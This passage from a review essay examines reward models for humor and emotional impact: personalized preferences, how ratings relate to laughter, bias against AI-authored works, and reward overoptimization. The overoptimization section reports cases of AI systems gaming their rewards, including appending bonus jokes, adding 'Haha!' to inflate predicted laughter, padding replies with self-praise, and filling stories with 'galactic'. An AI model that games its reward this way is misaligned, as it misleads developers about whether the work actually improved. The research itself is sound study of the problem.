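| Artworks | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.55 (100 ratings) |
| Photographs | 0.48 | No detectable gain | 0.50 (100 ratings) |
| Jokes | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.40 (50 ratings) |

The noise in one rating doesn't help to predict another, so these gains show that some personal taste is stable. The gain for jokes is small, however. Fifty ratings raised the explained variation from about 12% to 16%, which would improve pairwise accuracy from roughly 61% to 63%. When the crowd's average could not separate two works, the personal model predicted the person's order 54% of the time for jokes and 62% for artworks. Many other people had also already rated the jokes in this test. For a newly written joke, a model would have to rely on the text, and Higashi describes the available text features as weak.

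Personal models matter most when people want opposite things. Among the people who rated the artworks, preferences ranged continuously from strongly realistic to strongly abstract, and 28% of people were on the opposite side from the average, so a single score for everyone would steer them in the wrong direction. But when 129 students in Japan and China rated a selection of the same artworks, far fewer of them held opposite preferences, and the gain from personal weights was less than a quarter as large. How much of a taste is shared therefore depends on the raters as well as the works. In the first group, the weights were almost unrelated to age, sex or interest in art, so a developer could not have guessed them from a user's profile.

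Twenty ratings provided about two thirds of the full gain for jokes and three quarters for artworks. Bethi and colleagues, however, had about 140 training ratings per person and concluded that predicting individual taste would probably take orders of magnitude more. The conclusions probably differ because Bethi and colleagues trained a separate model from scratch for each person, while Higashi learned the dimensions from everyone and had to estimate only each person's weights.

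Using another person's weights can be worse than not personalizing at all. In an experiment on impressions of faces, Higashi's model scored 0.35 with a person's own weights, 0.30 with the crowd's average and 0.26 with another participant's weights. Other participants' weights helped only if their judgments were similar to the person's own.

Tests of personalized reward models for text have had mixed results. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports that existing models predict personal preferences with less than 70% accuracy. Models that reasoned in writing did better than others of the same size, and training on a limited amount of personal data brought small models close to the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Larger models were consistently more accurate in that study, but *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) concludes that size matters less than how well a model's design uses personal information. It finds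 that user profiles contain useful information, but that simply giving them to a reward model doesn't reliably help.

Personalization may not require labeled choices from each user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared six methods that fit a reward model to each user's choices with a ranker that was given only a profile of the user. Each system picked the best of 64 drafts. The ranker did about as well as one of the stronger personalized models on all three datasets, and the best method beat it by only about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measures how closely the chosen draft's wording matches a reference text, so a high score doesn't show that the user would have enjoyed the draft. Testing personalization for humor would mean collecting perhaps 20 ratings from each user, writing new jokes, and checking whether users laugh more at the personal model's picks than at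 those of a model trained on everyone.

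## Whether ratings record amusement and emotion

A reward model is trained to predict the ratings people give, which may differ from what they feel. For example, a model fitted to one person's ratings might correctly predict that she will give a new pun a 7 out of 10, but she could do so without smiling, perhaps because she admires how the pun works or knows that her friends would like it.

### Judging, feeling, showing and acting

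People can respond to a joke in four ways. They can judge it funny, feel amused, show amusement by smiling or laughing, and act on it by sharing the joke, remembering it or coming back for more. Similarly, a viewer can judge a film to be sad, feel sad, cry, and recommend it to a friend.

Feeling amused or moved, showing it, judging a work to be good and sharing it can each happen without the others. A comedy writer who has read forty scripts in a week may recognize a well-made joke without feeling amused. A viewer may cry when a dog dies in a film and still give the film two stars out of ten for manipulating the audience. Someone on a quiet train may find a joke hilarious but keep a straight face, and someone else may share the same joke because it offended them.

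A work that amused earlier viewers can produce a different feeling in new ones. *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* first tried to amuse participants with a clip from *When Harry Met Sally* that had worked in previous studies, including one with Japanese viewers. The study replaced the clip after ten participants because it was causing more embarrassment and confusion than amusement.

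The datasets behind reward models record judgments, such as caption ratings, and actions, such as Reddit votes, but not laughter or tears.

Automatic judges may rate a joke by whether it sounds like one instead of whether it amuses people. Sakabe and colleagues tested deliberately serious answers as well as the Oogiri jokes taken from the wrong prompt, which GPT-4.1 overrated. People gave the serious answers 0.98 out of 4 for funniness, slightly more than they gave the misplaced jokes. GPT-4.1 gave the serious answers 1.40, a full point less than the misplaced jokes, and the study's Google and Anthropic models also rated the misplaced jokes higher. People's funniness ratings were most closely associated with how relatable an answer was, while the models' were most closely associated with how novel they rated it. But these were LLM judges, and training on the raters' scores might have corrected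 the mistake.

### How closely funniness ratings follow laughter

Nobody can observe amusement directly, so psychologists compare what people report with what their faces do. Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013), in *Coherence between emotion and facial expression*, reviewed decades of these experiments. Some researchers calculated a between-person correlation, which is high if the people who rate a comedy film highest also smile the most. Others calculated a within-person correlation, which is high if each person smiles most at the jokes they rate highest. The within-person correlation matters more for reward models because these models have to rank works, and because people who smile at everything don't distort it.

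Two other studies give comparable figures. *Using Psychophysiological Measures to Examine the Temporal Profile of Verbal Humor Elicitation* used electrodes to measure activity in the muscle that lifts the corners of the mouth while presenting 36 people with jokes and ordinary sentences. *Are Clowns Good for Everyone?* compared hospital patients' ratings of a clown's visit with their smiles and laughter.

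| What people rated | What researchers compared with the ratings | Type of correlation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous films (review) | Smiling or laughter overall | Between people | 0.32 to 0.57 |
| Jokes, cartoons and similar items (review) | Smiling or laughter at each item | Within a person | 0.56 to 0.71 |
| Humorous films, moment by moment (review) | Intensity of smiling | Within a person | 0.68 and 0.73 |
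| Jokes and ordinary sentences | Smile-muscle activity | Within a person | 0.50 |
| Clown's visit | Genuine smiles | Between people | 0.57 |
| Clown's visit | Audible laughter | Between people | 0.46 |

A correlation of 0.6 means that a person's ratings explain about 36% of the variation in how much they smile. Ratings and amusement can still differ considerably, but a person's ratings seem to predict their own smiles far better than they predict someone else's ratings, since two people's ratings of the same jokes in the Jester collection have a correlation of only about 0.12. The comparison is rough because the laboratory studies may have used jokes that varied more in quality, and the study with ordinary sentences certainly made the task easier. Still, it suggests that differences between people are a bigger problem for a humor reward model than the difference between what people say and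 what they feel.

Smiles are an imperfect measure of amusement. In one experiment that Reisenzein and colleagues reviewed, a single joke made 57% of participants smile on average, but only 23% showed a Duchenne smile, which also raises the cheeks and is the kind psychologists associate with real enjoyment. In another study, an experimenter who clowned around got Duchenne smiles from every participant. Someone who reads a joke alone may be amused without showing it, so laughter is probably least informative for the short written jokes that reward models usually score.

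In the clown study, patients who gave more smiles without raised cheeks enjoyed taking part less (a correlation of −0.62). A model trained to predict viewers' facial responses to comedy would have to distinguish these smiles from genuine ones, or it would count discomfort as a sign that the comedy worked. Using predicted laughter as a training reward would raise the same problem.

### Hiding a smile and hearing others laugh

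People rated jokes almost as funny when they hid their reactions as when they listened normally, according to *Laughter regulation in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies* (Mitschke, Ziereis and colleagues, 2025). If people judged funniness partly by noticing their own smiles, hiding a smile should have lowered their ratings. In two experiments with 40 people each, participants heard recorded jokes with electrodes on their faces, first listening normally and then trying to hide their reactions. Their facial activity fell sharply, but their average ratings went only from 2.27 to 2.25 out of 5 in one experiment and from 2.01 to 1.89 in the other. Ratings therefore don't simply record visible laughter, and when people have a reason to keep a straight face, their ratings may be a better guide to amusement than their faces.

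Other instructions seemed to reduce amusement itself. Ratings fell to 2.08 and 1.70 when participants thought about the jokes in a way meant to make them less funny, and to 1.60 when they searched a picture for hidden objects while listening. But every participant received the instructions in the same order, and the ratings declined in that order, so some of the decline may have come from boredom after dozens of jokes.

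In a third experiment, 41 people watched a three-second video after each joke, showing someone either laughing or looking neutral. When participants were free to react, they rated jokes 2.41 after laughter and 2.07 after a neutral face. The laughter also made it harder for them to hide their own smiles. People can therefore judge the same joke differently depending on how others react.

Company can also increase laughter without changing the ratings. In *Social Facilitation of Laughter and Smiles in Preschool Children*, children laughed and smiled more at funny videos when they watched in pairs or groups than when they watched alone. They called the videos "very funny" in 13 of 20 ratings in groups, 12 of 20 in pairs and 11 of 20 alone, but these differences were not reliable. The scale had only three steps and most children chose the top one, so it could easily have missed a real increase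 in amusement. Either way, counting laughs in a group would overestimate how much the same children would laugh watching alone at home.

### Sadness and being moved

The link between reported emotion and facial expression is less clear for emotions other than amusement. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The intensity of reported emotion correlated at only 0.30 on average with the intensity of the expected facial expression. *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, a published reply, calls this a substantial association by the standards of social psychology. It also objects that the analysis excluded within-person studies and studies of amusement, where Reisenzein and colleagues had found the closest match.

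How closely reports of sadness match facial expressions depends heavily on how researchers produce and measure the sadness. When people imagined sad scenes, their reports correlated with activity in the frowning muscle at 0.24 on average. When people watched a film and rated their sadness continuously, their ratings correlated at 0.74 with how sad their faces looked to observers. Both correlations are within-person and come from the review by Reisenzein and colleagues. The film result is encouraging, but it comes from one study and tracks changes over time within a film, whereas a reward model has to compare one film with another.

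Being moved is even harder to read from a face. In *Emotional State of Being Moved Elicited by Films*, researchers recorded the faces, heart rates and sweat responses of 28 people during several kinds of film. Amusing films increased activity in the smiling muscle, but moving films didn't. Moving films increased activity in the frowning muscle, but so did a neutral film, and only one of the two types of moving film increased it reliably more than the neutral one. Detecting smiles would therefore miss the effect of a moving film, while detecting frowns could confuse a neutral film with a moving one. Researchers still mostly have to ask readers whether a story moved them.

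Ratings depend on how the question is worded. A viewer who cried at a film but gave it two stars would answer "How good was this film?" and "How much did this film move you?" differently. A reward model trained on answers to the first question would learn to give films like that one low scores, even if its developers wanted to measure emotional impact.

### Forecasting audiences from brain activity

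Brain activity might reveal feelings that people don't report. In neuroforecasting, researchers scan the brains of a small group of people while they listen to songs or watch advertisements, then use the group's average activity to forecast how a much larger public will behave. *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* lists successful forecasts for music clips, advertisements, requests for small loans, crowdfunding proposals, news summaries and video clips.

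Many of these forecasts rely on the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that becomes more active when people expect a reward. *When Brain Beats Behavior*, which studies crowdfunding, describes a study by Gregory Berns and Sara Moore that helped start the field. In that study, activity in the nucleus accumbens while people listened to unfamiliar songs forecast the songs' internet downloads two years later.

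How much brain scans add to asking people has varied. According to *When Brain Beats Behavior*, adding brain activity to people's reported feelings improved forecasts of which loan requests would succeed, but brain activity could not replace what people said and chose. In the crowdfunding study, brain activity could replace behavior because it predicted funding better than the participants' own behavior did.

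Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, used participants' behavior and brain activity to forecast outcomes in internet markets. The accuracy of forecasts based on behavior depended on whether the market resembled the participants demographically, but forecasts based on brain activity were better than chance in both cases. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that people's early emotional responses are more alike than their eventual choices. If so, some differences between audiences could arise when people turn a feeling into a judgment, and a reward model trained on ratings would learn those differences too.

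However, these results are weak evidence about humor or emotional impact. Scanning is expensive, so the groups are small, and the number of works limits the evidence even more. A study of 40 songs has only 40 outcomes to forecast, and a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant. If studies with weaker results tend to go unpublished, the published correlations will be too high on average. The studies also forecast actions, such as downloading a song or funding a project. Activity in a brain region that responds to expected rewards might show that people want to hear more of a song without showing that it moved them.

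A pun experiment shows how hard it can be to interpret brain activity. In *A funny companion*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 Mandarin speakers as they read puns and ordinary sentences. A computer program presented the same material to everyone, but some participants believed the messages came from an AI chatbot and others believed they came from a person. Puns scored higher than ordinary sentences in both groups, by 1.94 points out of 5 in the AI group and 1.63 in the other. The difference between the groups could be due to chance.

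The brain responses differed much more. About a second after the punchline, puns produced a rise in voltage that tended to be larger for material people rated as funnier. The rise was 2.68 microvolts for the AI's puns and 0.27 for the person's. If it measured amusement alone, the AI's puns would have been about ten times as amusing, which their ratings don't support. Rao and colleagues note that novelty and surprise also increase this response, and participants may have been surprised that a chatbot could make good puns.

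### What an AI label changes

Other experiments have tested whether stated authorship affects the ratings themselves, by showing people the same work with different labels. The clearest effect is in poetry. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalyzed the part of Porter and Machery's poetry study in which people rated ten poems, half of them by ChatGPT. Of the 466 people who saw labels, some read that a named poet had written each poem, and the others read that an AI program had. The poets' names raised ratings of how good the poems were by 0.81 points on a seven-point scale.

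Among 230 people who saw no labels, the AI poems averaged 5.30 and the human ones 4.18, a difference of 1.12 points. Changing the label therefore shifted ratings almost three quarters as much as switching between the human and AI poems. But the human label also included a famous name, which may have impressed readers more than the words "a human" would have.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) found a smaller shift for literary passages. When people chose which of two passages better matched a requested style, they picked the AI's passage 55.3% of the time without labels and 47.8% of the time with correct labels. The bias against AI-labeled passages also appeared with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so it doesn't depend on a famous name.

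For short stories, the effect appears to be smaller or absent. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave each of 254 people one of two AI-written stories of about 200 words, with a human author's name, an AI author's name or no author. Average ratings were 4.72 out of 7 with the human name, 4.52 with the AI name and 4.37 with neither, and the differences could be due to chance. Given the spread of the ratings, the AI penalty could plausibly be as large as about 0.6 points, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

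The label did change how long readers thought the story took to write. They typically guessed 148 minutes for the human and six for the AI. Readers who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, though enjoying it could equally have led them to guess a longer time. Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it had the AI label, but readers with a high opinion of AI were not, and the average hides this difference.

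Ratings of jokes may depend least on whether the label names a human or an AI as the writer. Besides their own result for puns, Rao and colleagues describe an experiment by Bower and Steyvers in which identical jokes got similar ratings under either label. One explanation is that a pun works through surprise, while readers of a poem about grief are more likely to think about the person who wrote it.

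Removing labels doesn't remove beliefs about the author, because people guess. Readers in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) rated Czech poems they believed to be by AI as less imaginative than those they believed to be by humans, 1.6 against 2.5. Yet the AI poems did about as well as the human ones or better when grouped by who actually wrote them. In an online test of 50 pictures that Chen and colleagues analyzed, 9,152 people judged their favorite picture to be human-made 77% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made 55% of the time. These studies can't show whether believing that a human made a work leads people to like it, or the reverse.

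### Should a reward model ignore the author?

A reward model that receives only the text gives a poem the same score whether readers were told it was by a poet or by an AI. Suppose readers would rate a poem 5.4 under a poet's name and 4.6 under an AI label. If the training ratings include equal numbers of both, the best single prediction is 5.0, which is wrong by 0.4 in either case. More ratings wouldn't reduce this error, because the text doesn't show which label readers saw.

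For many uses, it doesn't matter that a text-only model ignores the effect of an AI label. If a developer is choosing among poems by the same AI system, and the label lowers every rating by 0.8, the ranking stays the same. The error matters when the label affects some works more than others. Suppose readers would rate a pun 5.0 with any label, and a poem about grief 5.4 without a label but 4.6 with an AI label. A text-only model would choose the poem, but readers who saw the AI label would prefer the pun.

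Whether ignoring the author is a flaw depends on what the score is meant to measure. A literary competition may hide entrants' names so that judges assess only the writing, and a reward model for the same purpose should ignore the author too. But if the score is meant to predict how much a work will move readers who know that AI wrote it, the model should take authorship into account, because that knowledge affects their response. This matters most for memoirs, eulogies and letters of condolence, which can mean less to readers if nobody lived through the events or shares their grief.

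Collecting ratings without authorship labels does not fully solve the problem, because raters may reward writing that merely seems human. For example, a reward model could learn to favor invented personal details, which readers might resent once they learned who wrote them.

Developers could instead show raters the same authorship labels that the audience will see, and give the model those labels along with the text. Telling an LLM judge who wrote a work without collecting such ratings is riskier. In *The human-authorship halo*, a group of 13 AI models shifted toward passages labelled as human-written more strongly than people did, so their scores could exaggerate how much readers mind AI authorship.

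## What happens when AI systems are trained to raise the reward

If a reward model slightly overrates invented personal details, an AI system trained to raise the model's score may learn to put them in every story. A reward model's accuracy on existing works therefore doesn't show that its score will still measure humor or emotional impact once developers train on it.

### Why the top-scoring draft disappoints

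Suppose an AI system writes 100 drafts of a joke and a developer keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the joke's quality plus an error, and quality and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winner's score is about 3.5 units above that of a typical draft, but its quality is only about 1.8 units above. The rest of its lead is error, because choosing the highest score also favors overrated drafts. The funniest of the 100 drafts would be about 2.5 units above average, so choosing by score still gives the developer about 70% of the possible improvement.

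Errors can also be extreme. Suppose one draft in a hundred contains a trick that adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its quality. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of 10 drafts, the trick rarely turns up, and the winning joke's quality averages 1.0. With 100 drafts, 63% of batches contain the trick, and a draft with it almost always wins. The average winning score rises from 2.9 to 7.9, but average quality falls from 1.0 to 0.8. Raising the score so far that quality falls is called overoptimization.

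Training can spread a trick from one draft in a hundred to nearly all of them. The system may also start to write works unlike any the raters judged, and the reward model's errors could be larger on those works. That may be why training raised the reward model's scores in the caption contest experiments without improving the captions.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the general pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized a language model for a smaller model's score, the score the large model gave its outputs first rose and then fell.

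### Training for the funniest joke

In *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT 4.1* (2025), LessWrong user agg describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write jokes that GPT-4.1 would score highly. When GPT-4.1 rated only how funny each joke was, Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. When the scoring also rewarded originality, Qwen switched to absurdities and began adding "bonus jokes" at the end, which raised its scores. One joke with a tiny alien spaceship added at the end got 6 out of 10 for humor and 7 for originality. A later version of the scoring produced jokes about being scammed by the devil, some of which GPT-4.1 rated 9 out of 10. Scores rose steadily throughout, but agg didn't find the jokes funny.

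The scores also depended on how people asked for them. One commenter reported that Claude gave agg's final joke 6 out of 10, but only 3 after the commenter told it to expect both good and bad jokes and to be completely honest. Another commenter tried to reproduce this and got a 7. The experiment is anecdotal because nobody collected audience ratings. A reward model trained on human ratings might have scored these jokes lower.

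### Training for predicted laughter

Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, checked whether tricks could raise the reward and also trained Qwen3-30B, a larger open model, on it. The aim was to make the model good-humored in ordinary conversation. Qwen discussed office tasks, such as sorting a supply closet, with another AI model that sometimes joked, teased or complained. Larson didn't tell Qwen to be funny. After each of Qwen's replies, a third model, GLM-4.5-Air, predicted the next message, and the reward was higher if that message was more likely to begin with laughter. Larson also rewarded replies for staying on topic and not repeating earlier ones.

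Adding "Haha!" to a reply typically raised the predicted probability of laughter about 580-fold (an increase of 6.36 in its natural logarithm). A laughing emoji raised it about 310-fold, while "Okay." had almost no effect. A system trained on this reward could therefore score well by adding "Haha!" or a laughing emoji to its replies.

Larson's first fix was to delete laughter from the trained system's messages before GLM scored them. But the partner's laughter also raised the score, by enough to make predicted laughter six or seven times as likely on the next turn. Larson then deleted laughter from everyone's messages, which removed almost the whole effect of "Haha!", "lol" and other expressions on the filter's list. Three emoji and the emoticon "xD" weren't on it, and each still made predicted laughter at least 80 times as likely. But Larson had added all these expressions to the messages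 by hand. The trained system hardly ever used the four that the filter missed, so they can't explain its results.

Another possible reward measured surprise. A good comeback should be unexpected but make sense afterwards, so Larson had a model predict both an ordinary reply and a reply with a twist. The actual reply passed if a standard text-comparison model placed its meaning far enough from the ordinary prediction and closer to the twist. The test passed 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words had been shuffled into nonsense. A check for fluent language caught all the shuffled replies, but Larson dropped the surprise measure after it failed other tests and a version that combined it with the fluency check also rejected some witty replies.

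Larson also tried a humor scorer trained on ratings from *The New Yorker*'s caption contest. It had learned to rank new captions, but in conversation it tended to rank replies in the opposite order from GLM. Claude compared some of the replies the two disagreed on, and one author later reviewed such cases and usually sided with GLM when either reply was funny. This is weak evidence because it rests on one author's opinion, but it is another sign that a scorer for one kind of joke may not work for another.

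### How much funnier did the system get?

Larson trained the system in three stages and compared each version with the original model. The laughter score runs on a logarithmic scale from 0, for a predicted chance of laughter of one in 100 million or less, to 1, for certainty. The evaluation combined it with the other goals:

combined score = share of replies on topic × (1 − repetition) × (1 + 0.5 × laughter score) × format check

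The format check is 0 if any reply contains stray Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters or text between asterisks, and 1 otherwise.

| Training run | Weight on laughter in training | Gain in laughter score | Gain in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | Almost none | 0.059 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.0032 | 0.026 |
| Third, with everyone's laughter deleted | 0.6 | 0.0092 | 0.090 |

Before the third run, Larson set a target of 0.015 for the gain in laughter. The run achieved only 0.0092, and two repeat evaluations on new conversations gave 0.0148 and 0.0086. The combined score improved much more, partly because the number of conversations that scored zero fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. The system mostly learned to produce tidier conversation, since by the formula the extra predicted laughter accounts for only about 3% of the combined gain.

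A gain of 0.0092 makes predicted laughter about 18% more likely, but the typical predicted chance in the first run was below one in a million. It is unclear whether this increase would make a conversation any funnier, and no human rated the trained system's replies against the original's. The reward was also noisy, with GLM's predictions for the same conversation typically differing by a factor of four or five when it handled 200 requests at once. This noise may have made small improvements hard to learn.

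Larson's results therefore don't rule out that training can make a system funnier, but they show that a reward can seem to improve humor more than it does. Without the separate laughter score, the third run would have looked like a clear improvement in humorous conversation.

### Longer stories and self-praise

A system can raise its score in more ways when writing fiction than when writing a one-line joke, and one of the simplest is to write more. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on mostly Chinese writing tasks. One version learned from a scalar reward model and another from a generative reward model that compared two drafts at a time. The first version's responses were 45% longer. It used 22% of its text to explain its own work, often praising how well it had met the request, compared with less than 5% for the second version.

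The scalar version's responses also became largely unreadable in places. That version still scored highest in the comparison on WritingBench, a public writing benchmark, with 8.87. On the researchers' own test, which they found to agree closely with human judgments, it scored 2.83, while the version trained with the generative model scored 3.84.

Accuracy on existing texts would also have been a poor guide. The scalar reward model picked the preferred text in 64.7% of the researchers' creative-writing pairs, compared with 57.5% for the generative one. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the generative model's advantage in training, because Jia and colleagues also used different training algorithms, and the advantage may have come from comparing drafts with each other rather than from the model's written reasoning.

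The results also depended heavily on the starting point. When Jia and colleagues began with a system that had already learned from examples of good writing, the scalar version scored 3.69 and the generative version 3.93. People compared these two systems on 166 tasks and saw no difference in 120. They preferred the generative version in 28 and the scalar version in 18, a gap that could be due to chance.

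### Nonsense that sounds literary

Some AI models overrate nonsense even when no system has been trained to produce it. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, asked OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate the literary quality of short texts out of 10. According to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), an AFP article in The Star, he began with plain sentences about a man who sees a surveillance camera in the rain, then added bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon until little meaning remained. One of the most extreme versions included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models consistently rated the nonsense higher than the plain text, even with their reasoning features on.

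Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a literary experiment, and suspects that someone at OpenAI modified the model to recognize them. If so, the change, like Larson's list of laughter words, covered known examples but left the weakness in place. Heilig warns that the effect can also pass from one model to the next, because companies increasingly use AI models to judge other models' output.

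Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, doubts that people are so different from LLM judges. If human raters also give high marks to obscure but impressive prose, a reward model trained on their ratings will learn to do the same, and replacing an LLM judge with human ratings won't fix the problem.

### Stories that all turn galactic

LitBench's scalar reward model, which was trained on Reddit votes, seems to have a similar weakness. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues used it to train a Qwen3.5 model to write stories. The reward kept rising, but the stories' score on an outside benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

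The system's written reasoning also changed, although the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. Training on the reward model's score seems to have led the system to associate the task with that forum's audience, which fits the view that a reward model learns one audience's taste. But the system may simply have recognized the style of the prompts.

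Baldo and colleagues tried to stop the decline by changing the reward during training. Every five steps, an AI model called GLM 5.2 read 32 recent stories with their scores and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor. It could then add a penalty for one habit. A smaller AI model checked every new story for the habits on the list, and the system received:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the story

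The list grew to 15 habits, beginning with dialogue that sounds profound but contradicts itself or goes in circles. Others included sentimental epilogues that continue long after the story ends, villains who change sides after one short speech, and heroes who grow to cosmic importance. One penalty was for a twist revealing that a character's guilty act secretly saved many lives.

With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, though the reward model's score rose less. This apparent success is uncertain because GLM 5.2 also graded the benchmark stories and would tend to give higher grades to those without the habits it had objected to. In the study's other task, mental health counseling, two more AI judges confirmed the improvement, but Baldo and colleagues didn't repeat this check for stories, and no human readers compared the stories. The "galactic" result is firmer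 evidence of overoptimization because anyone can verify it by counting words.

### When a more accurate judge gives a worse reward

If more accurate reward models were also better to train on, developers could choose among them using ordinary preference pairs. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested that premise in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, using a design much like that of Gao and colleagues. They trained a large reference judge on LitBench pairs, and it agreed with 79% of the Reddit votes on held-out stories. They then used it to label more pairs, trained smaller judges on those labels, and used each smaller judge to train a story-writing system.

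At every size, the smaller judges that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict matched the reference judge's labels more often than those that answered directly. But in seven of eight comparisons, the reference judge gave a higher peak rating to the writing system trained with the judge that answered directly. In another experiment, the writing system trained with a judge at 79.2% accuracy was better than the one trained with the same judge after more training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

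Longer training could also reverse the gains. One system's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, slightly below the 542 of a system trained with a judge that had not learned from any labels. On the usual Elo scale, the reference judge would pick a story from the system's best version over one from its final version about 85% of the time.

Raychev and colleagues caution that their reference judge is itself a learned model and may not reflect what readers want. It learned from votes on human-written stories, and its agreement with those votes doesn't show that it can judge AI stories produced late in training. It also answered directly, like the judges whose writing systems it rated higher, so it may have shared their errors. When the researchers asked another AI model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the direct judges' systems in 42, close to an even split. The finding that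 accuracy is a poor guide to training fits the *Writing-Zero* result, but it remains unclear which type of judge is better.

In one system trained with a direct judge, 94% of the stories at its highest-rated point had the same opening line. The reference judge compared stories one pair at a time, so it could not detect this repetition across the full set.

### Can developers contain the problem?

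Optimists can reply that these are early experiments and that developers will fix the rewards as they find faults. Some evidence supports them. Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges generally trained better writing systems, even when the judge was already larger than the system it trained. The usual safeguard is to penalize a system for moving away from its starting point. When strict, this penalty may prevent some tricks, but it can also prevent most of the improvement. In the same study, relaxing it from its strongest to its weakest setting raised the peak rating from 357 to 1122.

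Penalties work well against faults that nobody would defend, such as garbled text, but are harder to justify for matters of taste. The Reddit users whose votes trained LitBench's reward model may enjoy sentimental epilogues. If they do, a penalty written by GLM 5.2 replaces their taste with an AI model's. A developer would need to ask readers whether each habit is a fault before penalizing it.

Even then, a habit may be a problem only because it is so common. Baldo and colleagues describe a counseling system that started about 60% of its replies with "Okay", which is harmless in a single reply. A sentimental epilogue can suit a story, and penalizing every such epilogue would remove the good ones too. A reward that compares many works could target the repetition directly, for example by lowering the score of a story whose opening line the system has already used. Repetition is especially damaging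 to jokes, because a twist the audience has heard before no longer surprises them.

Fresh ratings are the most promising remedy, but these studies barely tested them. The closest attempt was in counseling, where Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on about 15,000 new pairs to make it penalize the habits on their list. Its accuracy on ordinary test pairs hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new system on it, the reward again rose while the benchmark score eventually fell, and most of the system's habits were new. But AI models had labeled the new pairs, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people judged the system's latest output and developers updated the reward model repeatedly.

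Human checks can be inexpensive. If readers compare stories from an earlier and a later version of a system, about 400 independent choices are enough to distinguish a 55% preference from an even split. A developer could run this test at regular intervals, stop training when readers no longer prefer the newer version, and use their choices to update the reward model. Each reader should see several stories from the same version, because someone who enjoys one story may tire of the others if they are too similar.

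## How well test screenings and pilot tests forecast audiences

The film comedian Harold Lloyd was testing new films on small audiences by 1928, and television networks later began testing pilots, the trial episodes of proposed series. Like reward models, these tests use the ratings of a few people to predict how a larger audience will respond. Many of the tested works are then released to the public, so decades of predictions can be compared with outcomes.

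### How the tests work

For a test screening, a studio recruits people to watch an unfinished film and then fill in a scorecard, which may ask whether the film was excellent, good, fair or poor. Some stay for a focus group, in which a moderator asks what they liked and what confused them. *Test Screenings*, a Los Angeles Times article from the late 1990s, describes screenings held up to six months before release, early enough for filmmakers to cut characters or shoot a new ending.

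In that article, Joe Roth, then Disney's chairman, says that 50 viewers usually give the same result as 500. This is plausible when opinion is lopsided. If 70% of the public would like a film, a sample of 50 would typically miss that figure by six or seven points, and a sample of 500 by two. Fifty viewers can reveal an ending that most people hate, but they can't reliably distinguish two edits of similar quality. Five hundred viewers in one theater also hear each other laugh, so they provide less evidence than 500 people watching separately.

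Joseph Farrell, who had worked for the Harris political poll, made test screening systematic when he founded the National Research Group in 1978. The film writer Rebecca Keegan told the radio program On the Media that Farrell brought polling methods to a business that had little hard data on its films, trailers and posters. She thinks testing works best for films meant for a broad audience, because viewers recruited by age and location won't necessarily like a difficult drama about sex addiction, even if it would please the people who choose to see it.

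Broadcasters also wanted to know how people reacted from moment to moment. According to Time's *What Do They Like?*, Paul Lazarsfeld of Columbia University and Frank Stanton of the radio network CBS started work on a machine for this, later known as the program analyzer, soon after they met in 1937. A later Time article describes television versions from the 1960s. CBS's test viewers pressed a green button when they liked what they saw and a red one when they didn't, while others turned a dial between "dull" and "very good". One research company was about to attach electrodes to viewers' fingers, on the theory that people who enjoy a show relax and sweat less, though by that measure a gripping thriller might score worse than a boring one.

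Brooks (1991), in *Uses and Misuses of Program Research*, considers dials useful for finding strong and weak moments but says they can't replace questions about a complete pilot. Brooks, then head of research at the cable channel USA Network, also warns against relying on a single question such as "How likely would you be to watch this show?" because the answer depends on what else is on. He prefers to ask separately about the characters, the story and whatever makes the show feel new, and finds that the appeal of the characters best predicts how a series will do.

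### The report on the *Seinfeld* pilot

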